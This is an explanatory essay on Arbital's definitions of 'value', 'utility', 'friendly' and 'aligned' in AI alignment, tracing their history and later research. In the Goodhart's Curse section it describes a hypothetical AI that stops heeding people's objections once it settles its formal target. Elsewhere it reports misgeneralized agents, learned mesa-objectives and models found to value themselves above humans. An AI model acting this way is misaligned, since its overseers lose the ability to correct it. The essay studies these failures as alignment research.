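# Arbital's definitions of "value", "friendly" and "aligned" in AI alignment theory

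## Why Arbital fixed the meanings of words, and the five meanings it separated

Arbital was a website for explaining difficult subjects, active from 2015 to 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote most of its best-known pages on artificial intelligence. Besides making arguments about those risks, he defined newly coined phrases and ordinary words such as "value" and "utility", which people already used in several senses when discussing AI.

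Arbital defined these terms for the subject now known as AI alignment. Yudkowsky (2015), in *AI alignment*, described it as the problem of developing advanced machine intelligences so that running them has good outcomes in the real world. An AI does whatever its construction leads it to do, which may differ from both what its makers asked for and what they hoped for. Anyone discussing the problem therefore has to refer to several different "goals", often in the same sentence.

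### The site and its survival

Yudkowsky pitched the idea for Arbital in the summer of 2014 to Alexei Andreev, a programmer, who turned it down but took it up in January 2015. Yudkowsky designed the product and Andreev wrote the code. They wanted to build a better Wikipedia, in which each page would explain one concept and the software would arrange pages in an order suited to the reader. AI safety was the main subject they wanted to explain, but they doubted that a site filled mostly with Yudkowsky's writing on it would be widely accepted. In 2016 the team turned to mathematics, and then to a system for debating claims. Many people wanted to read the explanations, but very few would write them. Work stopped at the end of 2017, and Andreev arranged to hand the software to MIRI. He later told this history in *Arbital postmortem* (2018).

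The site then deteriorated until it loaded slowly and accepted no new accounts. In February 2025 the team behind LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and AI, worked with MIRI to copy the public pages into the forum's wiki. Their announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, estimates that Yudkowsky contributed "something like a quarter million words". The pages are also on an older mirror, GreaterWrong. The most important page for this subject, a list of conventions for words about wanting, has the same wording on both sites.

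### Equivocation and the glossary rule

Equivocation means using one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. Suppose an AI's builders hope it will make people happy. They argue that the AI's goal is human happiness, that a more intelligent agent achieves its goal more fully, and that a more intelligent version of the AI will therefore produce more human happiness. Both premises sound right, but "goal" means what the builders hoped for in the first and whatever the AI's workings steer it towards in the second. If those differ, extra intelligence may make matters worse.

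AI researchers had faced a similar problem before. The essay *danger of suggestive terminology* reproduces an older complaint that programmers' habit of labelling parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" is "a major source of simple-mindedness in AI programs". Naming a part by its purpose helps in ordinary programming, where the part does what its name suggests, but in AI the name can suggest an ability that nobody has yet shown the program to have. The essay notes that Yudkowsky had also criticised such names in earlier writing.

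Arbital's remedy was an editorial rule in its *Glossary (Value Alignment Theory)*. An author who used a word that readers could mistake for ordinary English, such as "value" or "utility function", had to create a page giving its special meaning and link to that page at the word's first use in any confusing context. A phrase such as "value alignment theory" needed a link to the page on its concept, but no glossary entry. The distinction makes sense because readers know to look up an unfamiliar phrase but assume they already understand "value".

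### Senses A to E

Arbital's *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* lists five meanings that a discussion of an AI's goals has to keep apart:

- **Sense A:** what the programmers explicitly said they wanted to achieve by building the AI.
- **Sense B:** what they meant, perhaps without words. This is the standard they would actually use to rate outcomes if they could look at them.
- **Sense C:** what they should want from the AI, according to some view of what is right.
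- **Sense D:** the preferences that the AI explicitly represents, if it represents any.
- **Sense E:** what running the AI tends to bring about in the world.

The conventions page describes these as different "intensional concepts", even if their "extensions" prove to be identical. A description's extension is whatever it refers to, and its intension is the meaning that determines what it refers to. For example, "the cheapest dish on the menu" and "the dish the cook makes best" may both refer to the lentil soup on a given evening. The descriptions still differ in meaning, and they would refer to different dishes if another dish became cheaper than the soup.

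If an AI project goes well, what the programmers meant (B) and what the AI represents as its preferences (D) will rank outcomes the same way. Anyone who wants to claim or doubt that this has happened needs a separate term for each, because if one word covered both, the claim would be true by definition.

Arbital's *Programmer* gives the word "programmers" a special meaning, the human beings who create the AI by whatever method. They may write algorithms by hand, or they may spend years teaching the system, choosing its experiences or labelling examples for it to learn from. So the scheme does not assume that anyone typed in the AI's goals, and the people at a laboratory who train a neural network count as its programmers.

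The conventions page then assigns words to these senses. Each word is a reserved term, which is an ordinary word given one fixed technical meaning within a subject. Some of these meanings cover two of the five senses.

| Reserved term | Senses covered | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Value | C | Also refers to B for a speaker who holds that B and C are the same |
| Intended goal | B | None |
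| Desire | A or B | Only for desires of a human kind |
| Preference | B or D | For humans and AIs; what the agent explicitly wants |
| Preference framework | No letter given | More orderly than the mass of human desires, looser than a utility function |
| Utility | D or E | Only for agents that behave roughly like maximizers of expected utility |
| Optimization target | E | For anything that steers towards a result, including things that are not agents |

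"Utility" means the quantity an agent acts to maximize in expectation, which is the average over possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an act has a 90% chance of gaining 10 units and a 10% chance of losing 100. Its expected utility is 9 minus 10, or minus 1, so the agent would rather do nothing. The quantity need not be good. The conventions page stipulates that, for an AI that cares only about paperclips, one outcome has higher utility than another exactly when it contains more paperclips.

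"Optimization target" is broader still. Natural selection has no mind, but it tends to produce organisms that pass on their genes, so one can say its optimization target is genetic fitness. Arbital used "preference framework" for constructions that do not fit the standard mathematics, such as a set of preferences that changes when somebody presses a button.

Arbital did not fix the meanings of "goal" and "want". "Goal" may refer to any of the five senses, or to a step that an agent takes only as a means to something else. "Want" applies equally to people and machines. Writers could use these everyday words when precision did not matter, but this kept the word that had led to the faulty argument about happiness still in use, without a fixed meaning. The conventions page describes its terms only as ones that people "have advocated" so far.

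### The smiley-face example

Yudkowsky's *Intended goal*, a short definition last updated in June 2015, gives the example that separates the meanings most clearly. A programmer wants to create worthwhile happiness, but the AI covers the universe with tiny molecular smiley-faces because that maximizes its formal utility function.

With a few details added, the example shows all five senses. Sense A is the programmers' announcement that they are building a machine to make people smile more. Sense B is their intended goal of worthwhile happiness, which they may not have put into words. Sense C is what they ought to want. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters will say that C is the same as B, while someone who also values knowledge or freedom will say that the programmers aimed too narrowly. Sense D is the formula in the AI, which counts smile-shaped objects. Sense E is what the AI brings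 about, a universe of molecular faces.

D and E agree in this story, but they can differ. An AI with the same formula and very little power might find that jokes are the best way to raise the count. Running it would then tend to produce laughing people, and its makers might conclude they had succeeded. If the AI later learned to build molecules, E would change completely while D stayed the same. The earlier argument about happiness contains a related mistake, because it switches from sense B in its first premise to sense D in its second.

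Yudkowsky also had an explanation of why people fail to foresee the molecular faces. The index of Arbital's *AI alignment* summarises it under the title "Missing the weird alternative": when people consider ways of producing smiles, they automatically search among the ways they would like themselves, so they hear sense A and supply sense B without noticing.

### Value and utility as two separate scores

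The invented scores below illustrate the distinction. Let V be the value of an outcome and U the utility that the AI assigns to it.

| Outcome | V | U | U minus V |
|---|---|---|---|
| People live well and smile more often | 90 | 40 | −50 |
| Drugs keep people smiling all day | 10 | 70 | 60 |
| Molecular smiley-faces cover the universe | 0 | 100 | 100 |

An AI that chooses the outcome with the highest U chooses the third, which has the lowest V and is also where U overstates V the most. Real scores would be more lopsided. *Goodhart's Curse*, an Arbital page now on LessWrong, guesses that a world of truly happy humans would contain only about one part in 10<sup>30</sup> of the smiles physically possible.

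Yudkowsky coined "Goodhart's Curse" for this pattern, in which a powerful search for high U tends to find the places where U exceeds V. This happens even without malice in the AI, because the AI looks for very large values of U, and those are unusually likely to be mistakes. The name combines two older ideas, Goodhart's Law and the Optimizer's Curse. Goodhart's Law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The Optimizer's Curse is a statistical effect that appears even when the errors cancel out on average.

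In the example for the second idea, an agent chooses among ten actions. Five are really worth 10 each, and the agent's estimates of them err by about 2 in either direction. The other five are really worth minus 20 each, and the estimates err by about 100. The errors average zero, but if they are normally distributed, the highest estimate will be about 12 on average among the good actions and about 96 among the bad ones. The agent will pick a bad action about nine times in ten.

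Yudkowsky added a third quantity, T, to show why it isn't enough for the AI to treat U as an uncertain estimate and improve it as it learns. T is the formal target that the AI is estimating. Learning brings U closer to T, but it doesn't close a gap between T and V that exists because people made a mistake when they defined T. Suppose they define human values by reference to human brains in some particular way. A young AI is unsure what this definition implies, so it pays attention when people object to its plans. A more advanced AI scans a brain, settles the question, and finds that the definition as written implies giving everyone heroin. It then ignores people's objections because it can learn nothing new about T from them.

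The curse does not always occur. If the 40 in the first row of the table were 110, the AI would pick the best outcome. *Goodhart's Curse* gives a counterexample in which a visible and a hidden quantity follow a joint bell curve and tend to rise together, so choosing the highest visible value is still the best way to get a high hidden value. It also acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly written out the exact conditions for the curse. The later post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* starts from that admission. It also cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that, under certain conditions, leaving any term out of a reward function makes it possible for the measured reward to rise while the true reward falls.

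### Where the pages disagree

Arbital's usage did not always follow the scheme. On the conventions page, "utility" can refer to D or E, that is, to what an agent represents or to what its behaviour brings about. LessWrong's *Utility*, last edited in December 2015, gives a separate, narrower definition. The word "always refers to a goal held by an artificial agent", and the agent must have probabilistic beliefs about the consequences of its actions and a sense of how much better one outcome is than another.

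A trained system might reliably behave as if it were maximizing the number of smiles, even though it contains no count of smiles. Under the conventions page, it has a utility in sense E. Under the narrower definition, whether it has one depends on what it takes to "hold" a goal. One could reconcile the two by saying that an agent holds whatever goal its behaviour pursues. But the conventions page lets "goal" mean anything from A to E, so the definition of "utility" depends on a word with no fixed meaning.

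There are smaller slips. The *Utility* page on LessWrong warns against ascribing utilities to humans without further justification, because human choices are too inconsistent, yet the summary of "Missing the weird alternative" describes human brains as searching for "high-utility-to-us" ways of producing smiles. The discussion of Goodhart's Curse uses value more loosely, describing V as what is "in our hearts" and what people "truly intended". Under the conventions, those phrases describe the intended goal (sense B), whereas value is sense C. The two are the same only to a reader who already believes that what people deeply mean is what they should want. The scheme was supposed to leave that question open, so this slip is more serious than the others.

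### Later vocabularies that draw similar lines

Other researchers later separated an AI's goals in similar ways. In 2018, Ortega and Maini of DeepMind distinguished ideal, design and revealed specifications. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) restated the three as objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is the one they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is the one that best describes what happens.

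In an experiment in the same paper, the revealed objective differed from the ideal and design objectives. Researchers trained an agent in a simulated world to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, with a reward for each correct visit. During training, a partner that knew the order was often present, and the agent learned to follow it. Shah and colleagues then substituted a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, and the agent kept following it even as penalties mounted. The reward had been correct throughout, so the ideal and design objectives matched, but the revealed objective was to follow the partner.

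*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is about trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach an objective. In its terms, the base objective is the standard by which training selects a system, and the mesa-objective is the standard by which the resulting system selects its own actions. "Mesa" comes from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". The behavioral objective is the one the system appears from outside to pursue. If all the doors in a training maze are red, training that rewards reaching doors may produce a system that seeks red things.

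The three vocabularies line up roughly as follows.

| What the term describes | Arbital | Ortega and Maini | Hubinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the makers said | Sense A | None | None |
| What the makers had in mind | Sense B | Ideal | Intended goal of the programmers |
| What the makers should want | Sense C | None | None |
| What the training process rewards | None | Design | Base objective |
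| What the system represents inside | Sense D | None | Mesa-objective |
| What the behaviour amounts to | Sense E | Revealed | Behavioral objective |

The fourth row shows that Arbital's senses A to E don't include the reward function used in training, although its definition of "programmers" allowed for training. In the smiley-face story, the utility function is "actually encoded in the AI", so the programmers specify the same formula that the AI represents. A reward function, however, is not a spoken wish, and a trained system need not contain a copy of it. The later schemes include the reward function but omit sense C, the question of what anyone should want.

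The resemblance between Arbital's definitions and later ones is not evidence that the later ones came from Arbital. Shah and colleagues and *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) both credit the distinction between ideal and design to Ortega and Maini, without mentioning Arbital there. Hubinger and colleagues cite a different Arbital page, "Optimization daemons", whose term they considered misleading and hoped to replace. They give no source for "intended goal of the programmers", a phrase plain enough that two groups of writers could have arrived at it separately.

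## "Value": a word left open on purpose

Arbital defines "value", its word for sense C, as a variable that depends on the speaker, and does not choose a theory of what is good. The word stands for the speaker's ultimate goal, which is whatever property the speaker wants, or should want, to see in the final outcome of intelligent life that began on Earth. One speaker may mean human flourishing, another may mean fun, and a third may mean whatever morality requires without yet knowing what that is.

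Arbital called "value" a metasyntactic variable, a term from programming. Someone explaining how to sort a list may call the list "foo". The name means nothing, and the explanation holds for any list. "Value" works the same way in a sentence such as "it is hard to make an AI produce outcomes of high value".

### Why one placeholder could serve many views

Arbital argues that although people disagree about the right goal for advanced AI, most of their answers lead to the same technical problems. Someone who wants an AI to promote happiness and someone who wants it to protect freedom both have to convey to it which things in the world count. They also both need its preferences to stay stable while it modifies itself, and a way to correct it if they described the goal badly. Using "value" as a placeholder for any of these goals lets writers discuss the shared problems once while the debate about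 goals continues.

What Arbital calls the value selection problem is choosing which ends an AI should serve, along with the political difficulty of getting its builders to adopt them. The value loading problem is getting the AI to serve those ends. Arbital uses "value" to mean whatever ends are chosen.

The case for leaving "value" open depends mostly on the claim that most views share the same technical problems, and Arbital became more careful about that claim. It wrote in one draft of the entry's summary that "it turns out" the overlap is tremendous, and in another that the overlap is "arguably" tremendous.

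Arbital let the meaning of "value" vary with the speaker, but it rejected the idea that each person has their own values and nobody can be wrong. People do talk each other out of views about what is worth pursuing for its own sake, and afterwards they regard the old view as a mistake. Two speakers who use "value" differently may therefore be giving rival answers to the same question.

Arbital did allow for views that people cannot share. If Alice wants to own the whole world, and would still want to after unlimited reflection, Bob and Carol have no reason to join a project with that aim. According to Arbital, even a very small project was unlikely to build such an aim into its AI. That is a guess about how people cooperate, so it does not apply to a project that Alice controls alone.

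### Extrapolated volition

Arbital listed several views of what "value" could stand for and developed one of them at length. On this view, people should want what they would want with more knowledge, more time to think and better self-control. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates the idea with a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator, which has lemonade but no orange juice. You "extrapolate" your friend's "volition" when you bring the lemonade because you think they would ask for it if they knew what you know.

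Yudkowsky's version extends a person's thinking by supposing that they know more facts, consider more arguments, and understand and control themselves better. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes might stop after seeing how much of the campaign came from bitterness towards the people who wear them. Only valid arguments count, because a superintelligence might also change a person's mind with a spiral pattern that hacks the brain.

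The theory has to explain how people can be wrong about what is right, so Arbital compared rightness to number. Six apples on a table have no tag marked "6", but there are six of them even if everyone miscounts. A pill that makes you see seven does not add an apple. Likewise, a pill that made you want to murder would not make murder right, because you would then want something other than what is right. "Right" refers to the result of extrapolating the mind you actually have, and people remain uncertain about what is right because nobody can yet compute that result.

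The philosopher G. E. Moore's open question argument poses a difficulty for defining "good" as "what extrapolated volition recommends". If the two meant the same thing, asking whether extrapolated volition is good should be trivial, and it isn't. Arbital replied that two descriptions can refer to the same thing without this being obvious, and that recognizing it may take long thought.

Another difficulty is whose volition counts. Arbital's entry for "value" describes what a supermajority of humans would agree on after reflection, whereas the longer account fixes the meaning of "right" separately for each person at each moment. This difference matters only if people's extrapolated wishes don't converge. In that case, two people who say "right" refer to different things, and the theory comes close to the relativism that Arbital's placeholder was not meant to imply.

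### The other candidates

The standard desires view identifies value with things people already prize. The philosopher William Frankena's list of such things includes truth, happiness, love and achievement. Arbital linked this view to "Fun Theory", the study of what forms those goods might take for minds beyond human ones. Supporters of the view may accept that reflection would correct the list but still expect the corrected list to look much the same.

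Beginners often give immediate goods as the meaning of "value", such as "cure cancer" or "don't turn the world into paperclips". These make poor ultimate standards, since a world without cancer could still be terrible. People who hold what Arbital called deflationary moral error theory often end up with a similar list. They think that talk of rightness is confused and that programmers are only doing what they want, but they would still prefer not to be turned into paperclips.

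Finally, some people think value is one simple thing. Arbital's example is the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said at a Singularity Summit (dated "20XX" in the entry) that any agent's only proper goal was to increase the compression of sensory information. If that were true, some standard problems would disappear, such as edge instantiation, in which an AI satisfies its stated goal in an extreme form that its makers never wanted. Someone who values only compression has no reason to object to extreme compression. The programmers would still have to make the AI care about compression and keep caring as it modified itself. The placeholder still covers this view, but a sentence such as "value is hard to specify" would be false if the view were right.

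### Moral internalism and AI rights

Arbital named two further views that the word "value" might not fairly cover. Moral internalism, in Arbital's sense, holds that every sufficiently powerful mind will come to pursue the same end, and that this end is what is right. If so, nobody needs to load value into an advanced AI, because it will come to pursue the right end by itself.

Arbital considered this false. An AI that cares only about paperclips can reason without error. It follows whichever plan yields the most paperclips, and moral arguments don't change which plan that is. Someone who insists that a valid moral argument must move every mind could conclude that no moral argument is valid, but that conclusion would not move the AI either. Otherwise, they have to call the AI unreasonable without being able to point to a fault in its reasoning. Arbital thought calling it unreasonable was dangerous,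 because this might lead developers to expect good behaviour by default.

According to the AI rights view, the alignment problem is misconceived. People who hold this view believe that all AI designs have desires of their own, that no AI will gain enough power to wipe out humanity or block other AIs, and that a good outcome leaves everyone free to pursue their own ends and trade. Choosing an AI's motives is then unnecessary and may violate its rights. But the second belief is a prediction, and someone who doubts it still has to ask what an AI would do with that much power, even if they accept the moral claim.

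A commenter on Arbital's entry objected that philosophers use "moral internalism" differently. In metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean, the term usually concerns the link between moral judgement and motivation, so that someone who says a thing is valuable also values it. The commenter suggested a new name, a warning to readers or a section on the metaethical positions, and offered sources. Arbital also uses the phrase "universalist moral internalism", which is at least more specific.

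The objection is correct. Arbital's glossary was meant to prevent equivocation, but it gave "internalism" a second meaning. Internalism in the philosophers' sense does not make alignment moot. A philosopher who holds it can say that the paperclip AI makes no sincere moral judgements, and so has none to motivate it. Such an AI is just as dangerous. A reader who knows the academic meaning could therefore think that Arbital had dismissed a position its argument never addressed.

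### The Genie and the word "beneficial"

Value is a standard for outcomes, and an AI can help bring about good outcomes without having that standard in its own preferences. Arbital's example is a "Genie", an AI that carries out its users' wishes. This Genie's preferences are about how to follow orders. It tries to do what the users know they mean, after the wishes have gone through checks. Its preferences don't need to describe a good future, and much of the responsibility for a good outcome falls on the people making the wishes.

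Suppose the users ask the Genie to eliminate malaria, approve its plan and later discover that the plan has ruined a region's harvests. Even if the Genie followed its order-taking rules perfectly, the ruined harvests make the project a partial failure by Arbital's definition, because success depends on the value of what happened. If the users instead make wise requests and the results are excellent, the project has succeeded, even though the Genie has no concern for human welfare.

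Arbital reserved "beneficial" for things that are good by this standard, meaning whatever the speaker means by "really actually good", with no mistakes in the evaluation. For someone who accepts extrapolated volition, a beneficial policy is one that their extrapolated volition would approve of. Someone with no developed theory can use the word for whatever they ideally ought to want. Its opposite is "detrimental", which LessWrong's *'Detrimental'* page (last edited by Yudkowsky in June 2016) defines as what the speaker would call "really actually bad".

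The word is useful because an AI could learn to impress its judges without doing any good. If the Genie hid the ruined harvests and its users rated the project a triumph, the project still would not be beneficial.

### Whose standard, and how neutral

The definition is not entirely consistent. On the conventions page, "value" means what the programmers should want, but the Genie passage uses it for whatever the AI's creators "are targeting for real-world outcomes", which is closer to their intended goal. Elsewhere in the same entry, value is the output of the selection process, which can produce a bad choice.

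If an AI's builders sincerely want a world in which everyone obeys their founder, and the AI brings it about, then by the Genie passage's definition they have solved the value alignment problem. By the conventions page's definition, they have solved it only if they should have wanted that world. Letting the meaning of "value" depend on the speaker partly resolves this conflict, since the builders can call the project a success in their sense and a critic can call it a failure in hers. But then listeners can't tell what "they solved value alignment" means until they know who is speaking, which is awkward for a phrase that Arbital meant people to share.

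The placeholder is also not fully neutral between moral views, because it rates final outcomes. Many people think that some acts are wrong whatever their consequences, a view missing from Arbital's list. Someone who holds it may refuse to tell one lie even to prevent five other people from lying. A standard based only on outcomes would favour the single lie, since it results in fewer lies.

Arbital also takes a side by treating value as something that people must convey to an AI, which internalists and defenders of AI rights deny. Arbital acknowledged this and offered "alignable values" as a neutral name for the views that share the technical problems. It still kept "value" as the ordinary term, though using "alignable values" throughout would have shown readers each time that some views were excluded.

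### The dispute over "human values"

Many writers on AI say "human values", which adds uncertainty about which humans they mean. LessWrong's *Human Values*, last edited in September 2021, defines them as "the things we care about" and that we would want an aligned superintelligence to support. The forum's wiki now also holds Arbital's entry, which does not define value by what anyone cares about.

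On 15 November 2025, Nina Panickssery argued in *Don't use the phrase "human values"* that the phrase hides the difference between what people prefer and what is morally good. The "human" could be the writer, any one person, most people or humanity after long reflection. The phrase can also assume that everyone would agree in the end. She advised writers to say whose preferences they mean, or to say "moral goodness" if they mean that. In a comment elsewhere, she added that people who speak of maximizing human values rarely intend to include Hitler's, so the phrase sounds descriptive but involves a moral judgment.

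A reply in the comments defended the vagueness, and its writer expanded it into a post, *The ambiguity of human values is a feature not a bug*. Newcomers to alignment tend to argue at once about which principles an AI should follow, because everyone has opinions about them. The post compares this to a committee that spends its time on the colour of the bicycle shed while planning a nuclear power plant. It argues that the central problem is understanding how minds work and how to point one at anything at all. A vague word lets listeners fill in their own ideal and move on. The post also uses the word for something in human psychology that differs from preferences, goals and morals and that nobody can yet define well.

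The first defence is close to Arbital's case for a placeholder, but Arbital required authors to link the word to its definition. Panickssery objected that readers of "human values" get no such warning and won't guess what the writer intends. She proposed "alignment target" or "developer's goal" instead, and the reply's author largely agreed where those phrases fit. But "developer's goal" describes what the developer has in mind, which leaves out the question of what the developer should want.

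Her other replacement, "preferences", is also ambiguous. Another commenter on Panickssery's post pointed out that a person may want to go to a shop only because they think it sells a certain food, so "their preference" could be for the trip, the food or whatever they want the food for. This ambiguity remains even when a writer specifies whose preferences they mean.

### "Values" in research from 2025 and 2026

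Some researchers now use "values" for what an AI itself prefers. *Utility Engineering*, a paper by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as "You receive a pet parrot". The researchers showed a model two descriptions and made it choose one. They repeated each question 20 times, half with the order reversed, so that a habit of picking the first option would not look like a preference. Their default method selects about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs.

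They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Each outcome *x* received an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time.

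For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the fitted utilities correctly predicted 92.0% of choices left out of the fitting, compared with 50.3% for a baseline that answered at random. More capable models generally gave more consistent answers, and the largest ones preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict the utilities from the internal activity of larger models, though hardly at all from that of the smallest.

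In Arbital's terms, these findings would be evidence about preferences or utility. The internal measurements bear on sense D, what the AI represents. The choices are weaker evidence about sense E, because choosing the parrot in a hypothetical question does not bring one about. Neither measures value in Arbital's sense, because a model could have perfectly consistent preferences for terrible outcomes. The paper reports some disturbing preferences, including those of models that valued themselves above humans.

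Mazeika and colleagues also tried to change a model's preferences. They used a language model to simulate an assembly of citizens with profiles drawn from the US census, then trained a small Llama model to match the assembly's choices. Agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The paper presents such assemblies as a guide to "collective human values", so it uses "values" both for what the model happens to prefer and for what people would like it to prefer. The experiment shows that training can move a model's preferences towards a chosen target. It doesn't show whether a simulated assembly is the right target, which is a question about value.

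In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) question whether anyone can align AI to human values. They argue that general-purpose models have too many possible uses and outputs for anyone to list, so no one can reach a fully aligned end state. They examined 94 research papers on value alignment and found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a substitute. This substitution risks reducing ideas rooted in a culture to a choice between two options. They also warn that when developers replace human judges with synthetic data and other AI models, people may lose ways to contest the values a system ends up with.

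Their review builds on *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and sometimes have no common scale for comparing those values. A person torn between caring for a parent and taking a distant job may have no settled way of weighing the two for an AI to discover.

This criticism only partly applies to Arbital, which left "value" undefined but explicitly separated it from preference and utility. A paper that never defines "value" and then measures preferences implicitly equates the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose aligning each AI with standards suited to its social role, such as those of a good assistant, which the people affected would negotiate. These standards govern how an AI should act in its job, whereas Arbital's "value" is a much broader standard for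 the final outcome of intelligent life. People may be able to agree on the role standards without ever agreeing on the broader one.

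## From "Friendly AI" to "AI alignment"

Yudkowsky used to call an AI that would turn out well "Friendly AI". He described the idea at length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), which MIRI published under its earlier name, the Singularity Institute. He uses the term there to mean "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals.

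### "Friendly" in 2001 and 2004

In the glossary of the 2001 document, Yudkowsky tries to rule out the warmth that the everyday word "friendly" suggests. According to the entry, he chose the term because it did not imply any particular internal design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. It covered any set of outward behaviours that a human would call friendly. He imagined a planet where people fight over which side of the road to drive on, though both factions ultimately want fewer accidents. A perfectly Friendly traffic controller would send cars to whichever side in fact had fewer accidents, without needing any fondness for drivers.

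The glossary uses "Friendly AI" to mean the field of study, an AI designed to be Friendly, or an AI that currently is Friendly. An AI designed to be Friendly may not turn out Friendly, since its designer can fail. Someone could argue that a project is building a Friendly AI (by design), that a Friendly AI harms nobody (in fact), and that the project is therefore safe. The glossary's entry for "conflate" describes this mistake as a philosophical "bait-and-switch". So Yudkowsky was already worried about equivocation in 2001, even though his main term was open to it.

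He also wanted Friendliness to go beyond what the programmers had in mind, so that a "truly perfect" Friendly AI would do the right thing even if all of them were wrong about what that was. In Arbital's later scheme, this moves the standard from the intended goal (sense B) to what the programmers should want (sense C). He proposed giving the AI hypotheses about Friendliness instead of a fixed definition. The AI would treat its programmers' statements as evidence about which hypotheses were true.

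Three years later, Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) opened with a "misleading terminology alert". He wrote that he was still using the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "superintelligence", although "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. "Intelligence" suggests something like a person, while an optimization process need only steer towards results, as natural selection does. The warning did not cover the word "Friendly", which also appears in the more accurate name.

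The meaning of "Friendliness" had shifted, though, from behaviour in 2001 to the objective, or "thing-we're-trying-to-do", in 2004. Yudkowsky now separated this objective from Friendly AI theory, the technical means of reaching it. He compared the objective to wanting to fly to London and the theory to explaining a Boeing 747. He complained that people preferred to argue about the objective because it was the easy part. Without the technical part, a designer's good intentions would have no effect on the outcome. One of his examples was an early version of the smiley-face story that Arbital later used to define "intended goal".

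The 2004 paper proposed extrapolated volition as the objective and distinguished "human", what we are, from "humane", what we wish we were.

### Arbital's entry for the old term

Arbital's entry *Friendly AI*, which Yudkowsky last updated on 29 December 2015, begins by calling "Friendly AI" "an old term". It defines a Friendly AI as an advanced AI successfully aligned with some idealized version of humane values, such as extrapolated volition. The definition uses "aligned", the newer word that was replacing "friendly".

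Yudkowsky added that the old term, "Friendly AI", had picked up "mild connotations of significant self-sovereignty". It suggested an AI that acts largely on its own judgement and can work out for itself which large-scale results are desirable, because that was the kind of AI he had first imagined. By 2015 he was also considering more limited designs, such as the Genie, which carries out its users' wishes and could work exactly as intended without being a Friendly AI.

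The entry uses "UnFriendly AI" only for an AI that is "specifically not targeting humane objectives", such as a paperclip maximizer. Some things are therefore neither Friendly nor UnFriendly, and the entry's examples are a rock and a Genie that considers only short-term objectives. The 2001 definition also excluded rocks, since they make no plans. But under that definition friendliness depended on an AI's actions, whereas in the 2015 entry it depends on the AI's aims. A paperclip maximizer with too little power to do anything except run a useful paperclip factory would meet the 2001 definition for as long as it stayed weak, but even then it would not meet the 2015 one.

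Other parts of Arbital continued to use the old words. *Value achievement dilemma*, a page about all the ways intelligent life on Earth might secure a good future, expresses the hope for an AI that is limited to set tasks and powerful enough "to avert the creation of other UnFriendly AI". Read literally, "other" implies that the task-limited AI is UnFriendly too, but elsewhere Arbital identifies that kind of AI with a Genie, which the entry had just classed as neither Friendly nor UnFriendly.

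### How "aligned" arrived

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had begun to write about "value alignment" in 2014. In an essay that November, he warned that an AI's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race", a passage that Yudkowsky later reproduced in the notes to *The AI Alignment Problem* (2016). Russell explained why a small mismatch matters. If a system optimizes a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values when this helps the objective even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible.

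Russell gave a household example of this in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The fridge is empty and the children are hungry, so the robot puts the cat in the oven, because its objective includes making dinner but gives no weight to the cat.

In a 2015 answer to the website Edge's yearly question for scientists, Russell partly blamed AI researchers for improving methods of maximizing a utility function while treating the function itself as someone else's responsibility. He suggested that machines could learn what people value by watching them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning infers that coffee is good for the owner. It does not start to want coffee itself, so "aligned" in Russell's usage does not mean that the machine and the person have the same desires.

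Arbital credits Russell with coining "value alignment problem", but the phrase "value alignment" is older. Shapiro and Schachter (2002) used it in *User-agent value alignment* for a version of the principal-agent problem, in which one party delegates work to another whose values differ. Their agent is a machine that can perceive and do only a few things, so the user and the machine don't describe the task in the same terms. The paper had little influence. The LessWrong user davidad, who traced the term's history in *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, counted 18 citations.

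In a discussion thread, *When was the term AI alignment coined*, someone who refers to MIRI as "we" recalls that Russell suggested the term to MIRI in 2014, before anyone was using it publicly. Another participant later asked Russell about this at an event, and he said he had not coined the name of the problem. These accounts could both be right, since Russell may have suggested a term he did not invent. If so, Arbital's word "coined" overstates his role.

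The first writer also reported that drafts of MIRI's research agenda still used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and had switched to "aligned AI" by 20 November. MIRI announced the finished agenda on 23 December in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).

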